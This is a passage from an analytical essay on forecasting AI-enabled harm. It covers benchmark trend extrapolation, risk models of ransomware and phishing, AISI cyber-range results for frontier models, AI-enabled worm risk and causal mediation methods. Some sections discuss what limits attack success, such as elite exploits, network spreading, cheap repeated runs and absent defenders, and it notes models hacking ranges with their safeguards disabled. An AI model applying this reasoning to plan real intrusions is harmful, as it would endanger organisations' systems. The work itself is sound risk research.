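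Scores have since gone well past that level. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026, with the same kind of basic software as in the February run. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that models with a simple set-up would reach 90% in January 2028, which was at least 16 months too late. Their forecast that the best set-ups would reach 90% around March 2026 was close, since Claude Mythos, which dates from April, is at 93.9% in Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking. Models may have solved some of the problems from memory. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the wording or the official solution of some problems, so those problems must have been in the training data.

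The forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was 55% with a simple set-up and 66% with the best one. This was probably too low as well. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved 76.5% when it had ten attempts at each challenge, about twice the rate of a model from that February. Ten attempts make the test easier, so this result doesn't prove the forecast was too low.

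Projections of the general score have also been too low. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models up to September 2024, and the line slightly underestimated scores over the following year. On the original scale, where GPT-5 scored about 2.6, the top score in their data rose by 0.35 units a year until spring 2024 and by 0.69 units a year after that. Extending the earlier slope would have predicted only about half of the later rise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the change to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

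### From a score to a harm rate

These results show that a general score can predict other test scores, at least over short periods. Neither paper tried to predict a harm. To do that, a forecaster needs a further link:

harm in year t = exposure in year t × h(S in year t)

where S is the general score and h gives the harm per unit of exposure at each score. Benchmarks contain no information about h, so the forecaster has to estimate it from past scores and harm rates.

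Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harm occurred 100 times per million uses when the best model scored 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 200 times when it scored 150. A straight line through those two points predicts 300 at a score of 160 and 400 at 170. A curve that doubles every 10 points predicts 400 and 800. Both fit the existing data exactly, and a third or fourth year of noisy data may not be enough to choose between them.

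The function h need not rise. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that a smaller share of conversations about self-harm went badly in 2025 than in 2024, even though the best models had become more capable. To predict this drop, a forecaster with only a general score would have had to guess that OpenAI was about to improve its models' responses.

### What a point on the scale means

Choosing between a line and a curve would be easier if a point on the index always meant the same amount of capability, but this is disputed. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The zero and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave the predicted test scores unchanged. It therefore makes no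 sense to call a model that scores 150 "25% more capable" than one that scores 120.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that even the intervals between scores come from the statistical model. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

Ho and colleagues began with a simpler model, in which a test score rises in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%, and chose the logistic curve as a smooth version of it. Improving from 85% to 95% takes as much extra capability as improving from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but three times as much on the logistic curve. The choice of curve therefore affects whether progress near the top of a test looks fast or slow.

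One reply is to tie the capability score to something more concrete. Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons, a measure from the evaluator METR based on how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line from the score to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The score accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This is good evidence that the score ranks models sensibly, but it doesn't settle what a given difference in score means. A typical year of progress adds 0.55 units to the score and multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so steady growth in the score corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

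A better reply is that forecasting doesn't require the units to be right. If the index stretches some intervals and squeezes others, an h fitted to past harm will have the opposite distortion, and the two distortions will cancel out. But this works only within the range of past scores. Next year's best model will probably score higher than any model so far, and the forecast will then depend on the shape the forecaster assumes for h. Forecasters should at least try more than one plausible shape and report how much the forecasts differ.

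### The best model or the models people use

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best model's score because the best models determine what AI can automate and are the most likely to create new risks. For many harms, that is the wrong score to forecast. For example, people who ask a free chatbot about a medical symptom may get an answer from a small, cheap model, and the rate of harmful advice then depends on that model.

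The difference can be large even among models released on the same day. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 in three sizes, which scored 150, 142 and 139 on an early version of Epoch AI's index with medium reasoning effort. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they scored 25%, 19% and 7%.

This also limits what a release date can predict. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the benchmark scores of all models, not only those at the frontier, their error was 0.068 using PC-1 and 0.146 using the release date. A forecaster interested in ordinary use therefore has to predict which models people will adopt, as well as how good the newest ones will be.

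The obvious alternative, an average score weighted by how much people use each model, can also mislead. As an invented example, suppose 95% of use goes to a model that scores 130 and 5% to one that scores 160. Suppose also that the rate of harm is 1 per million uses at a score of 130 and doubles every 5 points, which makes it 64 per million at 160.

| Method | Predicted harm per million uses |
|---|---|
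| Take the harm at the best model's score, 160 | 64 |
| Take the harm at the average score, 131.5 | 1.2 |
| Work out the harm for each model, then average | 4.2 |

Forecasters should average the harm across all uses rather than average the models' capability scores. If they use the average score, they miss the few uses of a strong model that cause most of the harm. If they use the best score, they treat all use as if it involved a strong model. Averaging the harm requires data on how much people use each model.

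For deliberate misuse, the relevant model is the best one an attacker can get. That may be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index overstates what attackers can do with these models, and a forecast based on it would be too high.

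### Which tests go into the score

Any single test is useful only for a limited time. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which uses competition problems. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition problems. A forecaster using only GSM8K would have seen almost no progress after GPT-4, and one using only OTIS Mock AIME would have seen almost none before it. The main reason for building an index is that combining tests of different difficulty solves much of this problem. The newest tests remain a weak point because few models do well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates their difficulty.

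The choice of tests is harder to fix. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably over-represents mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Developers can also publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores.

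A subtler problem is that people design benchmarks with current models in mind. The essay on the y-axis suggests that this could explain the apparent acceleration of 2024. If new tests happened to reward what new models were good at, those models would seem to have improved faster than they had. Epoch AI notes that growth in METR's time horizons also sped up that year, by about 40%, but according to the essay, both measures could share the same distortion. On SWE-bench Verified, models beat the early forecast for a simple set-up by a wide margin. Because that test already existed, the result suggests that at least some of the acceleration was real, although contamination weakens this evidence.

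Models with similar general scores can also differ widely on specific tasks. In the same Epoch AI data, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has an index value of 146 and GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort has 144, but the Gemini model solved only half as many FrontierMath problems. Forecasts that use several scores can change depending on which solution the fitting procedure finds. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four and places groups of people on them alongside the models. In four of its ten runs, the fit settled on a different solution, which moved the dates when models are predicted to overtake the top human groups by a few months to years.

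The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, which is its most serious gap for forecasting computer intrusions. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index that adds 34 such tests. Its scale is comparable to the general one, so it can show that a model is unusually good at hacking for its general level, or that cyber skill has made a one-time jump. But the method makes every domain's index rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the cyber index would not show if cyber skill grew faster than general capability for several years.

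## Forecasting from the steps that lead to a particular harm

A forecaster can also start from one kind of harm, list the steps that lead to it, and estimate each step. AI-assisted cybercrime is the best-developed example, because researchers have built detailed models of it and tested AI systems on many of the skills it requires.

### Listing the mechanisms

The forecaster needs a list of the ways AI could lead to the harm. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, an analysis for the Georgetown research centre CSET, Hoffmann (2025) derived one from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database. Harm is intentional when people build a system to do damage, misuse one built for something else, or attack one that someone else runs. It is unintentional when the AI makes an error, its human supervisors fail to catch a problem, or the system has harmful side effects in the setting where it is used.

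Most AI-assisted cybercrime is misuse, as when state-backed hackers from four countries used ChatGPT for phishing. Forecasting attacks on banks' own AI systems would need a separate forecasting model, because the frequency of these attacks depends on how many banks run such systems.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with capability, since many incidents involve single-purpose systems. In one incident, online groups had manipulated the results of an image search. Such cases show that a simple system can do harm, but a more capable one might still do more. Capability probably matters more for break-ins, which take skill, than for the incidents in the database as a whole.

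### From a scenario to an expected harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes six steps for estimating how much harm AI could cause through a particular mechanism. The forecaster chooses a scenario, builds a model of it, estimates the harm without AI, picks measurements of what AI can do, estimates how AI changes each part of the model, and combines the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

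A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues started from categories that allow 560 combinations. They dropped the unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favoured attacks that have been common. The nine scenarios that remained range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In the one they studied most closely, a criminal group of middling skill attacks small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

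The model of each scenario has four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine the first two factors into a total number of attempts, N. With P for the chance of success and h for the harm per success, the harm that AI adds is

ΔE[H] = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

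where 1 marks the values with AI and 0 the values without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year without AI, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $20 million. If AI raises attempts to 15,000, the success rate to 1.5% and the cost to $220,000, the expected harm is $49.5 million. No factor grew by more than half, but harm grew about two and a half times.

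Murray and colleagues based the values without AI on incident reports, case studies and published statistics, and had an expert review each model. They also tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that review catches gross errors, but it is weaker evidence that the other nine probabilities were right, since a plausible wrong number is much harder to spot than a planted one.

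### Steps in sequence and alternative routes

The chance of success, P, is usually the most complicated factor, because an attack has many steps. If every step must succeed, the probabilities multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. If an attacker can try several routes and needs only one to work, the chance is one minus the chance that they all fail:

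P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This second formula assumes that the routes fail independently. If the same alert security team blocks two routes, the true chance of success is lower than the formula gives. Murray and colleagues also allow for cases where attackers can try only one route, for example because a failed attempt would expose them.

How much a gain in AI skill matters depends on how the steps are arranged. In an invented example, criminals attempt an attack 10,000 times a year. They can get in by deceiving an employee, which works 60% of the time, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works 2% of the time. They then have to spread through the network (5%) and get the victim to pay (50%). The chance of getting in is 1 − (0.4 × 0.98) = 60.8%, so the chance of success is 0.608 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.52%.

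| Change | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|
| None | 152 |
| Exploiting flaws becomes ten times as successful (2% to 20%) | 170 |
| Spreading becomes ten times as successful (5% to 50%) | 1,520 |
| Spreading becomes ten times as successful, but the criminals can handle only 200 extortions a year | 200 |

A tenfold gain in exploiting flaws adds only 12% to the harm, because deception already gets the criminals in most of the time. A tenfold gain in spreading multiplies the harm by ten, because every attack needs that step. In the last row, the gain makes the people who negotiate with victims the bottleneck. A plain product of probabilities leaves out such a limit, so the forecaster has to add one. If the criminals can handle K extortions, the number of successful attacks is the smaller of N × P and K.

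Small gains at every step can matter more than a large gain at one. If an attack has ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time, it works 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it works 35% of the time. Someone who tracked only one of the ten steps would see its success rate rise by an eighth and miss the threefold rise in successful attacks. Specific indicators carry this risk, especially if general progress in AI improves all the steps together.

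### How much harm there is without AI

Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of about $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure comes from Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and then combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and data on worldwide security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound because it covers only what victims report to one country's police.

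The larger figure includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. If fear of AI leads companies to buy more security software, the figure rises even if no additional attack succeeds. It would therefore badly mislead someone forecasting successful attacks, though it may be a fair way to count the cost of crime to society.

### Choosing an indicator

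Nobody can directly observe how much AI has changed each factor. Murray and colleagues therefore use key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that a risk model links to its parameters. These are mostly benchmark scores, since red-teaming and trials with human subjects are expensive and their results soon go out of date. A good indicator has tasks that resemble the step in question, is trusted by other researchers, and leaves enough room above current scores to distinguish future models.

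The last condition is the hardest to keep. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges, when the best model they considered solved 55% of them. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as saturated. They preferred The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anterola and colleagues collected these results:

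| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The average for Mythos Preview matches the one AISI published for an earlier version, which completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* attributes the 6 completions to a later version. In May, Help Net Security reported a second result for GPT-5.5 of 3 completions in 10 attempts.

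Full completions appear to leap suddenly, while the average number of steps completed rises more steadily. Both are consistent with a gradual rise in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 90% of steps would complete the attack 3% of the time. At 95% it would complete it 19% of the time, and at 98.4%, 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry, so this is only an illustration. But in February 2026, when full completions were still at zero, the average number of steps completed would have given a forecaster some warning.

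With only ten runs, luck can also strongly affect the measured completion rate. For 2 completions in 10, Anterola and colleagues give a confidence interval of about 3% to 56%, and the same method gives roughly 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. They propose that developers add safeguards once the lower end of this interval is above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't trigger them. But by the method they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever a model completes the attack even once (for 1 in 10 it is about 0.25%), so one lucky run would still trigger the safeguards.

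### Computing budgets and attempts

A model's score on the simulated network also depends on how long the tester lets it work. GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), while the later models in the table had 100 million. Anterola and colleagues report that the larger budget improves performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Comparing results between years is therefore misleading unless the budget stays the same. AISI has found that raising the limits also changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

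The cost of running a model affects how many times a criminal can attempt an attack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight models. DeepSeek's model got much less far on the simulated network, so the cheapest run is not the best value for every attack. But repeated attempts raise the chance of success. A model that completes an attack 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs.

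That calculation holds only if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. AISI's network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, whereas a real company might notice the first failure and block the next four attempts. The forecaster should also count extra computing power in either N or P, but not both.

### Hacking time horizons and a harder network

AISI also estimates time horizons, like METR's, for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every 8 months, or 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026, as Help Net Security reports, AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the revised trend predicted. They solved nearly all the longest tasks in the set, so AISI could not measure their time horizons reliably.

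Forecasts based on specific indicators have underestimated progress, just as those based on general ones have. The clearest case is Zero Energy, a simulated research company that AISI spent five months building. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way through it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two had done so by December. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished.

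The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the hardened network. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it had earlier achieved the best result on the 32-step network, which was weakly defended. Doing well on a weakly defended network evidently didn't guarantee any success on a hardened one. Within a generation of models, the success rate on the hardened network then rose from zero to 100%.

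Setting P to 100% in a model of real attacks would still be a mistake. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the exercise was easier because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections, and because nobody was watching the network or responding. An error in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. A forecaster needs separate estimates for getting in and for evading a security team.

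The simulated network may also be more secure than many live ones, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre notes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. The median computing cost of $168 per successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't deter many criminals.

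### Turning test scores into parameters

To link a benchmark score to a parameter in the model, Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine an AI system that reliably solves benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty and mostly fails at harder ones. An expert might then estimate how likely a criminal group with that system would be to develop a given kind of malware. Repeating the question for about five levels of difficulty gives points that the forecaster joins into a curve relating benchmark score to the parameter.

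The experts first answer alone, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss their reasons and answer again. This takes a lot of work. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario, and nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts Murray and colleagues approached agreed to take part.

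The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. The estimate of total harm scales directly with these quantities, so disagreement about them matters most.

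Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the value without AI, and another expert gave the same estimate at every level of capability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average had reason to doubt themselves and should have given wider ranges. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the average and the width of its range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some outliers were about as sure as everyone else.

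For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total harm differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases, so the choice of experts can affect the forecast more than anything in the benchmark data.

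### Combining the estimates

In the last step, a computer picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and calculates the total harm. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of total harm. Each calculation uses only one expert's ranges, so it doesn't mix different experts' ideas of the attack.

The average of a factor can be quite different from the experts' best guess. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

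μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the most likely number of attackers is 100, the lowest is 50 and the highest is 600. The mean is then 175. If a later estimate keeps 50 and 100 but lowers the top to 200, the mean falls to 108, although nobody has changed their best guess.

Murray and colleagues estimated that current AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing, but lowered it in espionage by states and in ransomware attacks on large companies. Some of the simulated experts argued that today's AI tools would slow skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the two decreases are a good reason to agree.

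The models also hold defence fixed and assume that criminals have full access to the AI, both of which raise the forecast. But they lower it by giving little weight to rare disasters and leaving out the likely increase in attackers as attacks get easier. They also cover only attacks that people launch, which excludes break-ins by AI agents acting on their own during tests.

Using illustrative parameter values they chose themselves, Anterola and colleagues estimate that a developer releasing a model like Mythos Preview would have to limit criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service would give them to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion a year, or 13% of the $500 billion baseline. That increase would be well within the baseline's uncertainty interval, so only a series of yearly estimates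 made with the same method would have much chance of revealing it.

### Recorded vulnerabilities and damage

Total damage is hard to measure, so forecasters can instead follow an earlier step that someone already counts, such as the number of recorded software vulnerabilities. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

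About 98,600 of 100,000 recorded flaws have not led to a known attack. Researchers found many of these flaws while looking for ones to repair, and repairing a flaw makes an attack less likely. The number of recorded flaws could rise while damage falls if defenders find and fix flaws faster than criminals can use them.

But even at a steady 1.4% of a growing total, the number of exploited flaws would have risen from fewer than 700 in 2025 to more than 1,400 in 2026. This number is a closer measure of damage than the total, and its rise should worry a forecaster more. It still doesn't show how many organisations each flaw exposed or what the attackers did once inside. One exploited flaw might affect three small firms, while another might shut down hospitals in several countries.

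### Computer worms

Sometimes a single step does limit the harm. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue that this is true of worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves) that destroy or lock data. The bottleneck, they argue, is an "elite exploit", which works against widely used software, needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control.

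Their best evidence comes from April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. By Halstead and Righetti's estimates, WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The attackers' other skills can hardly have changed in two months, which suggests that they had lacked only the exploits. But this is a single episode, and states carried out the recent major attacks, so it is weaker evidence of what an individual criminal could do with the same tools.

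Many people would probably try to release damaging worms if they could. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, and such worms became rarer after security improved. The GovAI model multiplies how many actors are capable by how many are willing and by the likely damage. Halstead and Righetti worked through a scenario in which anyone can download the AI without safeguards, and it enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to each develop an elite exploit alone in three months.

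In this scenario, expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with good track records, with 17 to 21 people answering each round. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled under the scenario. Respondents broadly agreed on the size of the total risk, but disagreed widely on whether states would release such worms and on how capable mid-level attackers are. Their agreement on the total is less convincing because errors in these differing judgments may have offset each other, and because they had all read an earlier version of the report.

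The damage per worm is uncertain even if the attackers' skill is known. WannaCry contained a switch that stopped it after seven hours, apparently by accident, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to stay mostly within Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of the two could each have caused around $100 billion in damage. By their estimate, modest changes to WannaCry's code could have increased its damage a hundredfold, and no test of exploit-writing would have predicted that difference.

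The respondents also estimated when AI would reach the scenario's level of skill. The median date was 2031 among experts and 2029 among forecasters, but both groups answered before Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. They don't think the condition has been met yet, because no model of that strength is publicly available without safeguards. AISI finds that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber skill, and Haigh expects open models comparable to the Astra models in 2027. If such a model can also write elite exploits, the scenario would arrive two years before the forecasters' median date and four years before the experts'.

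## Checking whether the measured causes carry the whole effect

Halstead and Righetti's worm forecast depends on one skill, writing elite exploits. If AI also helps hackers in another way, such as adapting a worm to spread further, the forecast will be too low. Every forecast based only on specific indicators has this weakness, because it assumes full mediation, meaning that AI affects harm only through the measured causes.

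### Full mediation

Let X be general capability, M the mediators and Y the harm. Under full mediation, Y is independent of X once M is fixed:

P(Y | M, X) = P(Y | M)

In an invented example, AI models have either weak or strong general capabilities, and some can write working exploits. The table shows how often intrusion attempts succeed.

| | Weak models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate if the model can't write exploits | 2% | 2% |
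| Success rate if the model can write exploits | 20% | 20% |
| Share of models that can write exploits | 10% | 80% |
| Success rate across all models | 3.8% | 16.4% |

Attempts with strong models succeed about four times as often as attempts with weak ones, so general capability predicts success quite well by itself. But among models that can write exploits, strong and weak ones succeed equally often, and the same is true among models that can't. The general score therefore adds nothing to the prediction once we know whether a model can write exploits.

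The same holds outside the example. The forecast from M and X with the smallest expected squared error is E[Y | M, X]. Under full mediation this equals E[Y | M], the best forecast from M alone, so adding X can't reduce that error.

The argument holds only if M is complete, free of measurement error, and known for the forecast year, and nobody has that year's value yet. If criminals take a year to adopt new models, this year's general score may be the best available guide to next year's rate of successful attacks. X will then improve the forecast even under full mediation.

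### Missing paths

The most obvious way for full mediation to fail is for AI to contribute to the harm by a route that isn't on the forecaster's list. Medical researchers face the same problem when they use a surrogate, a measure that replaces an outcome that is slow or hard to observe. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a review of surrogates in medical trials, points out that a treatment can affect the surrogate and survival by separate routes, so that both improve even though the surrogate has no effect on survival. Similarly, exploit-writing scores might rise alongside damage that comes from AI getting better at sorting stolen data.

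Forecasters who build their list of causes from existing tests are likely to miss some routes to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 test only for risks their designers had defined in advance. Only two were suited to finding unforeseen risks.

A forecaster can also identify the right route to harm but measure only part of it. Yu and colleagues give refusal rates as an example. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm in one benchmark and 84.8% of those about sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Requests about sexual content were also more than a hundred times as common in a sample of real conversations. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate by how common the requests are, which gives about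 1 failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content. (Their table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their formula.) These results differ by a factor of about 800, mostly because of how common the requests are, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

### Noise in the indicator

Even a complete list of mediators won't carry the whole effect if they are measured poorly. Suppose the exploit-writing test in the first example gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Of all weak models, 8% pass because they can write exploits and 18% pass by mistake, so only 31% of the weak models that pass have the skill, compared with 94% of the strong models that pass. Intrusion attempts therefore succeed 7.5% of the time with a weak model that passed and 18.9% with a strong one. General capability has no direct effect here, but it helps the forecaster judge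 whether a model that passed can write exploits.

To see how much noise it takes for the general score to win, suppose that X, M and Y each have a variance of 1 and are related linearly, with

corr(X, M) = a and corr(M, Y) = b

Full mediation means that Y = bM + e, where the remainder e is unrelated to X, so the correlation between X and Y is ab. The forecaster observes only an indicator W of M, which equals M plus random error. The reliability of W, r, is the share of its variance that comes from M, so corr(W, M) = √r and corr(W, Y) = b√r. Squaring a predictor's correlation with harm gives the share of the variance in harm that it explains.

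| Predictor | Share of variance in Y | With a = 0.9, b = 0.7, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| M, if measured perfectly | b² | 0.49 |
| X, the general score | a²b² | 0.40 |
| W, the noisy indicator | rb² | 0.34 |
| X and W together | b²(a² + r − 2a²r) / (1 − a²r) | 0.43 |

The general score explains more than the indicator whenever a² is greater than r. The strength of the link between the mediator and the harm, b, affects both predictors equally, so it drops out of the comparison. With these numbers a² is 0.81, so the general score predicts harm better than any indicator with a reliability below 0.81, even though the score is further from the harm in the causal chain. In a regression that includes both on the same scale, X gets a weight of 0.44 and W a weight of 0.26. A forecaster could easily misread these weights as evidence that most of the effect bypasses the mediator, when none of it does.

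The general score also contains measurement error, which reduces its advantage. If its reliability is q, it explains qa²b² of the variance and predicts better than the indicator only when qa² exceeds r. In the example, q has to be above 0.86. If q is 0.8, the general score explains 0.32 of the variance, slightly less than the indicator does. A composite of dozens of benchmarks could plausibly have a reliability above 0.86, but the reliability of a single demanding test is often much lower.

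The ten-run tests on AISI's simulated network show how this can happen. Suppose that models' true completion rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Ten runs per model then give a reliability of about 0.77, below 0.81. Forty runs give 0.93, which would be enough to make the indicator the better predictor.

Reliability also depends on which models the forecaster compares. If the models' true completion rates have a standard deviation of only 10 points, ten runs give a reliability of about 0.29, because luck accounts for most of the differences in the results. The correlation a would probably fall too among such similar models. All of these figures assume that the test measures the right skill, and more runs can't fix a test that measures the wrong one.

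### A common cause of the indicator and the harm

Something else may affect both the mediator and the harm. In invented units, let M be the success of intrusion attempts, Y the damage, and U the amount that criminals invest in their operations. Investment is unrelated to the capability of AI, X. It makes attempts more successful, and it also increases damage in other ways, for example by paying for people who negotiate with victims:

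M = X + U

Y = M + U

AI capability affects damage only through the success of attempts. But U equals M − X, so

Y = 2M − X

Raising general capability, X, by 1 without changing criminals' investment raises damage by 1. But a regression of damage on general capability and success gives X a weight of −1, because for a given level of success, better AI implies that the criminals invested less.

The same problem can hide a direct effect of capability on damage. If there is such an effect, so that Y = M + X + U, substituting M for X + U gives Y = 2M. The weight on X is then zero, even though half of capability's effect bypasses the mediator.

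Statisticians have made this criticism of medical surrogates. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing patients who happen to have the same value of a surrogate is not equivalent to controlling the surrogate in an experiment. A forecaster can still make accurate predictions with Y = 2M − X as long as investment behaves as it did in the past, but a regulator who used it to decide whether to limit capability would get the direction of the effect wrong.

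### Prentice's criterion

Medicine has a formal version of the full-mediation assumption, and researchers have long tried to use it. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) asked when researchers could replace a slow outcome such as death with a faster one such as tumour size. He required a surrogate to give a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome at all. This means that if the treatments being compared don't change the surrogate, they can't change the true outcome either.

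To make the definition workable, Prentice set out two main conditions. Let λ be the rate of deaths at time t, S(t) the history of the surrogate up to then, and x the treatment:

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

λ(t; S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

Under the first condition, patients with the same surrogate history die at the same rate whichever treatment they had. This is full mediation, with treatment corresponding to general capability. The second condition requires the surrogate to carry some information about the death rate. Prentice also had to exclude cases where a treatment changes the surrogate in ways whose effects on average risk exactly cancel out.

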